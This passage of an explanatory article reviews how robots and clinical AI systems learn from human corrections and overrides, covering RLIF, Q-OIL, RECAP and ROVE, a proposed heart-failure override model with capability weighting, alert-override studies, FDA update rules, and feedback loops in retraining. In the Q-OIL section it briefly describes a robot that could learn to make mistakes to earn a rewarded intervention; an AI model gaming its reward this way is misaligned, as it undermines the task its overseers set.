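| Walker | 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 | 20 |
| Walker | 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 | 39 |
| Hopper | 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

On the pen task with the 10% expert, RLIF succeeded 64% of the time, HG-DAgger 29% and DAgger 9%. On the walking and hopping tasks, RLIF's scores hardly depended on the expert's skill, while the copying methods scored lower when the expert was worse.

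Copying a poor expert's corrections was also worse than having no corrections. Luo and colleagues trained policies only to imitate a small set of demonstrations, without interventions, and these scored 54 on the pen task, 44 on walking and 65 on hopping. With the weakest expert on each task, HG-DAgger scored only 29, 12 and 25. But copying could be the better method when the expert was very good. In another version of the walking experiment, where the 110% expert intervened at random and controlled the robot 85% of the time, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly above RLIF's best score.

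When interventions came at random, RLIF lost its advantage on the pen task, averaging 35 across the three experts against 54 for HG-DAgger with its usual interventions. This makes sense, because a random penalty carries no information about which actions were bad. RLIF still scored well on hopping with random interventions, which is harder to explain, though some of its scores with random interventions varied a lot between runs.

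The main results depend on experts who could judge much better than they could act. On the walking task, even the 20% expert used a value function trained on data from the 110% expert to decide when to intervene. HG-DAgger's expert intervened whenever its own action differed enough from the robot's, so HG-DAgger didn't benefit from that better judgement. Part of RLIF's lead therefore comes from extra information rather than from better use of the same interventions.

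Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of worse judgement. With the 20% walking expert, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 when they trained the value function on a 60% expert's data, and to 34 when they used a 10% expert's data. With the 110% walking expert, the score fell from 109 to 79 when they used the 10% expert's data.

RLIF still depends on the expert, but more on how well she judges than on how well she acts. This helps when mistakes are easier to notice than to fix, as with the EduPanel experts who gave bad AI scores low ratings but didn't improve their own scores. It doesn't help when doctors wrongly think a drug is dangerous, because the penalty for being overruled would teach the model the same mistake as copying them would.

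Luo and colleagues then tried RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm, which used camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse, and the action just before that received the −1. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the robot reached a 100% success rate within six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes. On a second task, unfolding a piece of cloth, it reached 95% in seven rounds. Each success rate comes from 20 trials. A robot with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20, so the true rate on the peg task could be well below 100%. Even so, 20 minutes is very little training for a task this fine.

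### When do people actually step in?

RLIF's simulated experts compared the robot's latest action with their own and stepped in if theirs was clearly better. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked whether people do the same. They had eight participants supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs. They also trained a strong policy for each task and used its value function to rate every action and position.

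People tended to take over after the robot's position had stopped improving for a while or had started to get worse. The robot's latest action was about as good when they stepped in as when they didn't. For example, an arm that hovers beside a pen may make no single bad movement, but the person watching loses patience after a few seconds.

This helps RLIF in one way, because people who react to a stalled robot will penalise a policy that does nothing. But it also means the −1 often falls on an action that was no worse than the ones before it, so the algorithm needs data from more interventions to infer which earlier actions caused the delay.

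The participants' corrections were worse than both the trained policy's actions and demonstrations in which a person did the whole task. They also reflected different strategies. A person might grasp an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Both grasps work, but a robot trained to copy every correction may end up with an awkward mixture of the two.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people train simulated robots on two tasks with six different methods, in 48 runs. RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed. HG-DAgger learned something, but copying imperfect corrections held it back. This reverses the order that Luo and colleagues found with simulated experts. RLIF can work with people, as it did on the real robot arm, but its advantage in simulation seems to depend on experts who step in at more informative moments than people usually do.

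The choice of simulated expert can therefore change which method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated expert that usually steps in when the robot's value has risen by less than a set amount over the last *k* steps. Ranking the six methods with this expert gave exactly the same order as the human trials. A simulated expert that judged single actions, as RLIF's did, gave a ranking that matched less closely. However, they had tuned their expert on data from people, and they ranked only six methods.

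The Q-OIL method rewards corrections without assuming that they are right. The robot earns a reward when it completes the task, and each action the person takes during an intervention earns a small bonus. This makes the robot more likely to try what the person did, but if something else works better, the task reward will favour that. The bonus has less influence as the robot improves, because people step in less often.

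A bonus of this kind could backfire if it affected the value of earlier actions, as RLIF's penalty does, because the robot would learn to make mistakes that bring on a rewarded intervention. Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions. The first learns only from the task reward, while the second adds the bonus but uses the first to estimate the value of everything that happens afterwards, so the bonus applies only to the correction itself. When Teegavarapu and colleagues removed this separation, performance got worse as they raised the bonus.

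Q-OIL did better than all the other methods in the trials with people. On two tasks for a two-armed robot, the researchers compared it with a method that combines copying and reinforcement learning but gives no bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, and the other method never succeeded. In 10 attempts at pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded seven times and the other method three.

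The moments before an intervention can also provide training data. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) turned 876 corrections from 120 people into preference pairs. Some pairs record that the person preferred the path she steered over the one the robot had planned. Others compare moments before she stepped in, on the assumption that she thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse. One version of the method assumes a steady decline, and another allows the robot to do well for a while before its behaviour worsens, which is closer to what Teegavarapu and colleagues observed.

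Pairs based on the corrected path were especially good for inferring what the person wanted the robot to achieve, while pairs from before the intervention were good for predicting corrections. Using both worked well for both purposes, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data. A developer who stores only the correction therefore loses some useful information. However, Wang tested predictions about people, not whether a robot trained on these preferences does its task better.

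### Judging corrections by their results

The most recent systems for real robots use records of whether the robot finished the task to estimate how well each action worked, then copy the actions that worked best. This avoids a fixed choice between copying and penalising.

One of them is RECAP, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in November 2025. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. After each attempt, a person marks whether the robot succeeded. A value function learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success, and gives failed attempts a very low value.

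The system then calculates the advantage of each short sequence of actions, which is the progress it made compared with what the value function predicted. Suppose the value function predicts 60 more steps. If the robot takes 10 steps and the prediction falls to 45, those actions saved 5 steps and have an advantage of +5. If the prediction falls only to 55, their advantage is −5. The model trains on all of the actions, each labeled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold. When the robot is working, the developers give the model the positive label, and it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

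Human corrections are an exception, because RECAP always marks them as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues write that this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrective actions, but they also say that even expert operators can't guarantee interventions of consistent quality. They add that corrections do little for finer points such as speed. The researchers use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would be slow to find on its own.

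Training on the robots' own experience more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding a wide variety of laundry. The success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

It is less clear how much the corrections contributed. For assembling cardboard boxes, the developers collected 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them in each of two rounds, and successes per hour doubled by the end. But for folding T-shirts and shorts they used no corrections, and successes per hour still rose by 50%. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97% of the time from a starting position in which it had often failed. The main experiments don't compare RECAP with and without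 corrections on the same task, so the gains aren't evidence for copying the corrections.

Humanoid robots are a harder test of the assumption that corrections are good. In *ROVE* (2026), published in June by researchers at XPENG Robotics and several universities, an operator wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment controls the robot's whole body and both hands. She can't feel what the robot is touching, and her posture never quite matches the robot's when she takes over. Even skilled operators begin by hesitating, pulling a hand back or adjusting to the robot's pose, and the log records these movements as the start of the correction.

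The researchers trained the robot to wipe writing off a whiteboard and to put a slice of bread into a toaster, starting with a policy trained on about 220 demonstrations of each task. When they then trained the robot with HG-DAgger, which copied everything the operators did during interventions, it performed worse than the starting policy on both tasks and often moved hesitantly. Luo and colleagues had found the same pattern with poor simulated experts, but here the experts were skilled people using difficult controls.

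ROVE's own method follows RECAP in labeling each sequence of actions positive or negative, but it labels only the top 30% by advantage positive, and corrections have to meet the same cutoff.

The value function is also deliberately optimistic. Suppose that from a certain position half of the recorded attempts took 20 more steps and half took 120, because the operator fumbled. An ordinary value function would predict the average, 70. ROVE's gives a weight of 0.7 to results better than its prediction and 0.3 to results worse than it, and settles where the two balance:

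$$0.7\,(m - 20) = 0.3\,(120 - m) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 50$$

A correction that leads to success in 60 steps would look good compared with an average of 70, but poor compared with an optimistic prediction of 50. Optimistic predictions therefore make slow, clumsy recoveries less likely to get a positive label.

Over three rounds of collecting attempts and retraining, success rose from 45.0% (9 of 20 trials) to 80.0% (16 of 20) on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% (17 of 30) to 86.7% (26 of 30) on the toaster task. There were few trials, but success improved on both tasks, and the HG-DAgger robot had learned from the same kind of interventions.

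ROVE also includes a small test of where to put the penalty. RLIF places it just before the person takes over. ROVE places it later, once the operator has finished adjusting and the robot starts to make steady progress, so that the operator's early fumbling isn't counted as part of a successful recovery. Moving the penalty back to the start of the intervention lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, with other settings equal. The difference is three trials out of 20, so it's only weak evidence for the later position.

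Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, let the influence of a correction change as the robot improves. When a person overrides the robot, the system stores both her action and the one she rejected. Training pulls the policy towards the first and away from the second, with a strength that depends on which action the value function *Q* currently prefers:

$$\text{target strength} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_{\text{human}} - Q_{\text{robot}})}}$$

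Here $Q_{\text{robot}}$ is the value of the action that the latest policy would choose in the same situation. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, now used to decide how much to trust a correction. If the robot has since found a better action than the person's, her old correction loses some of its influence, but not all. Success on these tasks earns a reward of 1, and if the values stay between 0 and 1, the strength can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73.

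Mo and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to press a bell, push a ball and move a bag of sand. They report high success rates with less human effort than earlier methods needed. The bell task shows why they keep some of the person's influence. The arm can ring the bell quickly by swinging in from the side, but this risks knocking it over, so operators stepped in to make the arm approach from above. A robot trained without their preferences tended to drift back to sideways movements, because the task reward recorded only whether the bell had been pressed.

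In that case the person knew something that the reward left out, and a system that judged her corrections only by the reward would have discarded them. Sorting corrections by their results works best when the results are quick to observe and include most of what matters. A robot folding a T-shirt succeeds or fails within 200 seconds, but the doctor who declines to prescribe an SGLT2 inhibitor may wait 90 days to learn whether her patient went into hospital. She won't learn what would have happened if she had prescribed it.

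## How could a medical model learn from doctors' overrides?

Clinics seldom get quick, complete results that show whether a correction was right, so Singh and colleagues propose training the model mainly on the overrides themselves. Their system, described in April 2026, estimates why a clinician overrode the model and how far to trust that clinician on the subject. It is meant for long-term illnesses such as heart failure, because clinics see those patients repeatedly. They estimate that a clinician with 200 such patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Many of these clinicians would be nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can prescribe drugs.

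### Five reasons for an override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types. The table applies them to the heart-failure patient whose doctor declined an SGLT2 inhibitor.

| Type | Possible reason for refusing the drug | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient told her something that isn't in his record | The model's inputs, which lack that fact |
| Judgement | She has the same facts and thinks another drug is better | The reward model |
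| Workflow | The recommendation appeared while she was busy with something else | The way the clinic uses the system |
| Protocol | Her clinic lets only cardiologists start this drug | The model's information about the clinic |
| Capability | She has never started this drug and doubts she can do it safely | The estimate of her capability, and the help she gets |

A judgement override counts in full as evidence about the treatment. A capability override counts for less, and a workflow override doesn't count at all.

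Clinicians don't label their own overrides, so a classifier has to infer the type. If a clinician keeps the drug but lowers the dose, that suggests context or judgement, while sending the patient to a specialist suggests protocol or capability. A clinician who refuses the same advice for every patient probably has a different reason from one who refuses it for a few. The classifier also uses any reason the clinician gives and compares her decision with her colleagues' decisions. If 85% of the most capable clinicians accept a recommendation that she rejects, the classifier is more likely to label her override a capability problem. But a clinician who has noticed something her colleagues missed would show the same pattern of disagreement.

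### Weighting clinicians by capability

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but each score, $R(s,a,c)$, depends on the patient's state *s* and the payment contract *c* as well as the treatment *a*.

In training, each clinician's decisions get a weight that depends on her capability, κ (kappa), in the relevant area of medicine:

$$\beta = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

Here β₀ is a baseline everyone gets, and β₁ sets how much capability increases the weight. A decision with a weight of 1 has the same influence as two with a weight of 0.5.

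A clinician's capability has two parts: whether she can carry out the treatment safely (execution capability) and whether her usual practice aims at the best result for the patient (alignment capability). An experienced doctor who refers every heart-failure patient to a cardiologist, because her clinic has always done that, would score high on execution and low on alignment. Whoever gives her the low score must already have decided that she should treat these patients herself.

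The contract matters because a clinic that earns a fee for each visit has little financial reason to resolve a problem early. Singh and colleagues prefer contracts that pay for results. Their clearest example is ACCESS, a US Medicare scheme described in CMS's *ACCESS RFA*, which bases payment on whether a patient reaches a target such as controlled blood pressure within a year. But they don't expect a doctor to treat two patients differently because their insurers pay differently. Contracts affect care slowly, through the staff a clinic hires and the habits it teaches, both of which also affect capability. To separate the effect of the contract from that of capability, the developer needs data from several organisations with different contracts, because *c* hardly varies within one clinic.

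Singh and colleagues value "modify" responses from capable clinicians above every other kind. If a clinician changes 10 mg to 5 mg, the model learns that its advice was nearly right and that the dose should be lower. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that detail helps, though the systems it tested received feedback while working on a case, not in training. It compared different kinds of feedback after 150 errors by clinical AI systems. The systems fixed 24.8% of the errors by the next checkpoint when the feedback only rejected their answer and asked them to reconsider, and 73.6% when it gave the problem, the corrected action and the reason.

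### Suppression bias

The weights are mainly meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a model stops giving good advice because most of its users can't act on it. In their example, the right action is to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, but 70% of 50 clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they have little skill in treating heart failure (κ of about 0.2). A model that gives every clinician equal weight will learn to prefer referral and stop recommending the drug.

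Whether the weights prevent this depends on the numbers. In the simplified vote below, the other 15 clinicians have a κ of 0.9 and accept the advice, and β₁ is 1.

| Weighting | 35 who override | 15 who accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 35 | 15 | Advice suppressed |
| β₀ = 0.1 | 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 | 15 × 1.0 = 15 | Advice survives |
| β₀ = 0.5 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | 15 × 1.4 = 21 | Advice suppressed |

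If all 50 clinicians saw identical patients, the Bradley–Terry formula would give exactly these results. With β₀ at 0.1, for instance, the model would estimate a 59% chance (15/25.5) that the drug is preferable.

Singh and colleagues describe their framework as robust to suppression bias by construction, but in this example that holds only if β₀ is below 0.325, and they don't say what β₀ should be. Even at 0.1, the system keeps the advice only if it measures capability well. If it put the κ of the 35 clinicians at 0.35 instead of 0.2, their combined weight would rise to 15.75, enough to outweigh the other clinicians.

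The developer can also keep the recommendation unchanged and help clinicians follow it. Singh and colleagues' system would still advise starting the drug, but it would also show a less experienced clinician that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within range, suggest a starting dose and specify when to repeat the blood tests. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) suggests that clinicians can learn from this kind of support. An AI tool flagged possible errors during visits, and clinicians who used it gradually learned to avoid common mistakes even before the tool flagged them. For the clinician at the 10th percentile, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 20% to zero, without any need to retrain the tool.

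### How the system decides who is capable

At first, the system guesses each clinician's capability from her credentials, specialty and years of experience. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the capability estimates fixed and train the reward model on the weighted decisions.
2. Hold the reward model fixed and re-estimate capability, giving a higher κ to clinicians whose decisions the reward model predicts well.

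This is circular, because clinicians who agree with the model get more weight in its training. Suppose nine clinicians accept a recommendation and a tenth correctly refuses. With equal weights, the model gives acceptance a probability of 90%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each clinician's κ be the probability that the model gave to her decision, with β₀ at 0.1 and β₁ at 1. The nine now have a weight of 1 each and the dissenter has 0.2, so the probability of acceptance rises to 9/9.2, or 98%. After another round it is 99%, and it would be the same if the dissenter were wrong.

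The same calculation can undo the remedy for suppression bias. If the heart-failure example starts with equal weights, the model puts the probability of accepting the drug at 30%. The 15 capable clinicians who accept it therefore get a κ of 0.3, while the 35 who refuse get 0.7. The totals become 6 for the drug and 28 against, and the probability falls to 18%. Singh and colleagues plan to weight overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks, and they want initial guesses about capability to be weak enough that data quickly replaces them.

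The full system would estimate κ from many decisions and from what happened to each clinician's earlier patients, so one unusual decision would lower a good clinician's κ only slightly. The danger is greatest when most clinicians are wrong about a whole class of patients, which is the situation the weights are meant to handle.

Other signs of skill can also mislead developers. A clinician may respond slowly because she has harder cases, rather than because she is less competent. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions against inferring competence directly from response time or correction style, because both also depend on fatigue and familiarity with the software.

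### Checking the model against patients

Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity, so they keep patients' outcomes out of the two training steps and use them as a separate test. If the actions that the reward model scores highly are associated with worse outcomes in cases not used in training, the developers reject the model and start again with firmer initial estimates of capability.

This test works only if the clinic knows what happened to its patients and the developers can estimate what would have happened under the other treatment. Doctors may withhold a drug from their sickest patients, who then do badly for other reasons, so a simple comparison would make withholding the drug look worse than it was. Singh and colleagues say developers need statistical methods of causal inference, such as matching patients who were equally likely to get the drug, but don't develop these methods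 themselves.

The test also needs a lot of patients. Suppose 10% of heart-failure patients would go into hospital within 90 days without the drug, and 7.4% with it, a relative reduction of 26%. Even a randomised trial would need about 1,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. If fifty clinicians have 200 patients each, and one in ten has heart failure, that gives only 1,000 heart-failure patients. The developers could find out sooner whether the model is harmful overall by testing many recommendations together, but they could easily miss a single bad one.

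Better decisions don't always produce a measurable change in outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large randomised trial of a generative AI tool for frontline clinicians. The tool improved their decisions, but the researchers found no significant difference in patients' short-term outcomes.

The test is easier when the model predicts something that hospitals reliably record, such as death. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) examined whether hospital doctors agreed with an AI system's warnings that patients were likely to die, and which patients later died. The doctors' judgement didn't meaningfully improve the predictions. Relying on it was comparable to raising the threshold for a warning to 50%, although it identified more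 of the patients who died. If that holds elsewhere, retraining such a model on doctors' disagreements might help little more than changing the threshold.

### When capable clinicians share a mistake

Giving more weight to capable clinicians helps only if they are right. Suppose the two groups in the vote were reversed, so that the 15 capable clinicians refused the SGLT2 inhibitor because of a mistaken worry about potassium and the 35 less experienced ones accepted it. The good advice would win 35 to 15 with equal weights but lose 10.5 to 15 with β₀ at 0.1. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias. A β₀ of 0.5 would save the good advice in this version, but the same setting suppressed it in the original, so choosing the right setting requires knowing which group is right.

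Another example from Singh and colleagues has the same weakness. In it, experienced internists override the SGLT2 recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. Singh and colleagues read the 15% as a sign that the recommendation is correct for about 85% of the patients it appears for. The differences between the groups suggest that experience matters, but the 15% only measures how often the internists disagree with the model. They could be wrong to override the recommendation in many of those cases, or wrong to accept it in some of the others.

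Amplification could also affect some patients more than others. If capable clinicians treat minority patients differently without a medical reason, the model may learn to recommend different care for them, and the framework currently has no constraint to prevent this. Singh and colleagues suggest comparing the model with clinical guidelines, other sites and patients' outcomes. They also note that some clinicians accept every recommendation without thinking, and that a model can't learn from responses to advice it has stopped giving.

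All of this is still a design with no reported validation. The paper draws on work at a single deployment and calls its figures for the volume of overrides illustrative. Its authors, Singh and Gupta, also have a commercial interest in the idea because they lead Altitude, a venture-backed company that sells a platform for improving clinicians' performance. The paper argues that companies that record overrides from the start will gain a lasting advantage.

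### Three million alerts at one hospital

Clinicians don't accept or act on about 90% of decision-support alerts, sometimes for good reasons such as bad timing, according to *Why do users override alerts?*. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) covers 139 alerts that appeared 2,991,823 times over two years at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Staff accepted them 12.3% of the time, but the rate varied widely. They accepted 2% of reminders about patients' home medications and 61% of prompts about eye examinations for premature babies.

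The researchers trained models to predict whether staff would accept an alert, then extracted simple rules from them. One rule was that staff are unlikely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a hospice patient, which led to a suggestion not to show that alert for hospice patients. They kept a rule only if staff had declined the alert more than 98% of the time in the situation it described and it met other statistical requirements, which left 1,727 suggestions.

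People then judged whether the suggestions made sense. Of the 1,727 suggestions, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had made itself, and clinicians endorsed another 20 in interviews. These 96 suggestions would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. Two alerts, the reminder about home medications and a prompt to confirm that a patient had arrived in bed, account for 92% of that reduction. Most of the benefit would therefore have come from cutting administrative interruptions, which is very different from learning how to treat heart failure.

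Hundreds of the suggestions that weren't useful concerned alerts that the hospital had since retired or changed, so they weren't necessarily wrong. But some were clearly wrong, such as one to stop showing a suicide-risk alert to staff in a behavioural health department because they so rarely accepted it. Clinicians told the researchers that the department didn't affect whether the alert was appropriate, and that the staff might need more training. Capability weighting might not have helped here, because these staff would probably have started with a high κ for mental health.

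Other suggestions resembled other types in Singh and colleagues' scheme. One alert warned staff on the postnatal ward about painkillers that are unsafe in pregnancy, although the patients there had already given birth, so the hospital stopped showing it on that ward. Staff often ignored an alert about offering naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdose, when they were only renewing a prescription. The hospital kept that alert because Tennessee law strongly encourages doctors to prescribe naloxone. The model found all of these patterns in the same way, and people had to decide what each one meant.

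In earlier work, Liu and colleagues used predicted responses to filter alerts directly. Their model could have hidden 54.1% of medication alerts while losing only 0.9% of those that staff accepted. The 0.9% understates the risk, because it leaves out any important alert that staff wrongly ignored. For example, if staff ignored a suicide-risk alert, hiding it would count as a success.

The newer study was retrospective, so it can't show how the changes would affect patients. Vanderbilt University Medical Center listed a study of those effects at several hospitals as under consideration.

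### What happened when hospitals retrained

*Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the closest prospective tests, in which a model looked for bleeding in brain scans in Oslo. Over three months in 2024, it analysed scans from 2,167 patients, 154 of whom had a bleed. Radiologists marked its mistakes and redrew the outlines of the bleeds. The researchers then added 40 of these corrected scans to the training data.

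| Test | What the model got right | Before the 40 scans | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients seen during the study | Scans with a bleed (154) | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Patients seen during the study | Scans without a bleed (150) | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Separate test set | Scans with a bleed (70) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Separate test set | Scans without a bleed (150) | 94.0% | 90.0% |

On the study's patients, the retrained model found about 11 more of the 154 bleeds. The paper's headline improvement is larger, from 79.2% to 90.3% of bleeds found, but it compares the final model with an earlier version whose training data also lacked several hundred other scans.

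The gain may be smaller than it looks. The researchers kept the separate test set out of training, but they don't say whether they also kept out the study's patients. Radiologists corrected the 40 training scans during the same live evaluation, so the model may have been tested partly on scans it was trained on. Both tests also used the same 150 scans without a bleed, yet the number of false alarms barely changed in one and rose by about six in the other.

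Brain bleeds are also a favourable case for learning from corrections. A radiologist who redraws an outline is usually correcting something visible on the scan, whereas a doctor choosing a drug is predicting its effects. But the researchers used signed radiology reports to decide which patients had a bleed, so the test couldn't reveal a mistake that radiologists share. The study didn't measure what happened to the patients.

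Other systems also treat the expert's version as correct. *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* describes one that compares its outlines with a clinician's and adds the clinician's to the training data when the two differ by more than a set amount. This focuses training on the model's worst mistakes, but it also adds the clinician's worst mistakes to the training data, because those produce large differences too.

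*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) presents a more cautious method. When an expert corrects calculated values, the system writes a small program to reproduce the corrections. If there are at least six distinct corrected values, the system holds back 30% of them and accepts the program only if it matches at least 90% of the held-back values and at least 90% of the rest. This can catch a program that fits a few corrections by luck, but not an expert who makes the same mistake every time. The experiment couldn't test how the method handles such mistakes, because the researchers used reference answers in place of experts' corrections.

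Developers can also act on feedback without retraining. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a team read 107 comments about an assistant built into patients' electronic records. Some clinicians complained that it attributed statements to the wrong speaker, so the team rewrote the assistant's instructions and switched to software better at recognising voices. Reports of errors fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December. Clinicians may have become less inclined to report errors over that time, so the drop doesn't prove that the assistant improved by as much.

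### US rules on updating medical models

In the United States, the rules for retraining depend on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the software a medical device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the manufacturer of an AI device get approval for future updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

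This would suit a system like Singh and colleagues', which would update its reward model monthly. Such a plan's value depends heavily on whether the maker tests each update against something other than doctors' opinions.

Some treatment advice may not need a plan, because certain software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device under the law that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes one condition, that the software doesn't analyse medical images. A system like the one in Oslo therefore wouldn't qualify, but a model that recommends heart-failure drugs from a patient's records might. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA's guidance also relaxed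 its approach to software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate.

If the heart-failure model met all the conditions, its developer could retrain it on overrides without asking the FDA. The last condition could be hard to meet, though, because a clinician can't easily check a score learned from thousands of her colleagues' decisions the way she can look up a trial or a guideline.

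## What happens when a model is retrained on decisions it influenced?

Singh and colleagues would retrain their model every month on what clinicians did after seeing its advice. Those decisions partly reflect the model's influence, so its errors can come back as training labels:

1. The model shows its answer to the person reviewing the case.
2. The answer pulls her judgement towards it, or she accepts it without checking.
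3. The developer stores her decision as a label.
4. The next model learns from that label, including any error she let through, and shows the same error to the next reviewer.

Retraining a model on decisions it influenced can still correct its errors, but anchoring can slow the correction. Suppose a model overestimates patients' risk by 10 points. Its doctors would be right on their own, but after seeing the model's estimate they move only a fifth of the way from it to the correct value. Their labels are 8 points too high, and so are the next model's estimates. After five rounds of retraining the error is still 3.3 points, whereas one round on labels from doctors who hadn't seen the model's estimates would have removed it.

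Mistakes that reviewers miss can do more lasting harm when an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model makes the same mistake in every case of a certain kind, and the next model learns whichever label is most common for those cases. If reviewers catch the mistake 80% of the time, most labels are right and the next model won't repeat it. If they catch it only 30% of the time, most labels are wrong, and every later model will repeat the mistake until reviewers get better at spotting it.

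### Which errors get past reviewers

People catch some kinds of AI error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of conceptual errors, where the figure broke the rules for what counts as a valid answer. A model trained on the most common answers would therefore learn to avoid the first two kinds of error but keep making conceptual ones.

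In one table the suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it. Training the next model on the majority label would have introduced a mistake.

The experiment also tested whether people correct less when correcting takes more work. Half of the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the other half also had to type the right value. Those who had to type a value rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but overturned fewer correct answers, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work replaced one kind of mistake with another, although the paper's abstract presents it as harmful.

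Missed errors are probably worse for retraining, though, because each one repeats a mistake the model already makes. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more systematic errors when they started from suggestions and more random ones when they worked alone. They suggest that one group could judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that nobody saves effort by accepting an answer.

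Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Among the participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, the more sceptical half rejected more correct suggestions but missed fewer errors, and were more accurate overall. The test favoured sceptics, however, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, people who rejected more suggestions would mostly be rejecting correct answers, as in the break-even calculation.

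Neither a bonus for the best performers nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers from what they would have given alone.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compares labels people made with and without a language model's suggestions, in a preregistered experiment with 410 people on subjective labelling tasks. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The researchers then tested the model against both sets of labels. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels when people had seen its suggestions, although the model itself was no better. A developer who saw only the higher score could mistake the model's influence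 on its reviewers for accuracy.

Biased labels can also affect the next model. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes labelling contests in which contestants got feedback on some images but not on others. The choice of feedback images biased the labels they gave to the rest. Image models trained on statistically corrected labels gave more reliable probabilities and detected rare events better. The bias came from feedback rather than a model's advice, so the experiment tests only how biased labels affect a model trained on them.

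### When a wrong prediction comes true

In the cases so far, the label was wrong but the truth stayed the same. A model in an intensive care unit can also change what happens to the patient, which makes outcome labels unreliable too. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a model that predicts death. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctor believes it, the patient may receive palliative care instead of treatment, and die. The next model, trained on that death, then learns to predict death for similar patients.

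The simulations used records of about 31,000 patients at a Boston hospital, roughly 10% of whom died. In the worst case, doctors follow every prediction and every wrongly flagged patient dies. The table shows this worst case for 1,000 patients if the model flags 20% of those who would have survived, as in several of the simulations, and 70% of those who would have died anyway.

| | Without the model's influence | In the hospital's records |
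|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
| Patients flagged | 250 | 250 |
| Flagged patients who die | 70 (28%) | 250 (100%) |
| Share of deaths flagged | 70% | 89% |

According to the records, this model has never raised a false alarm. It has caused 180 of the 280 deaths.

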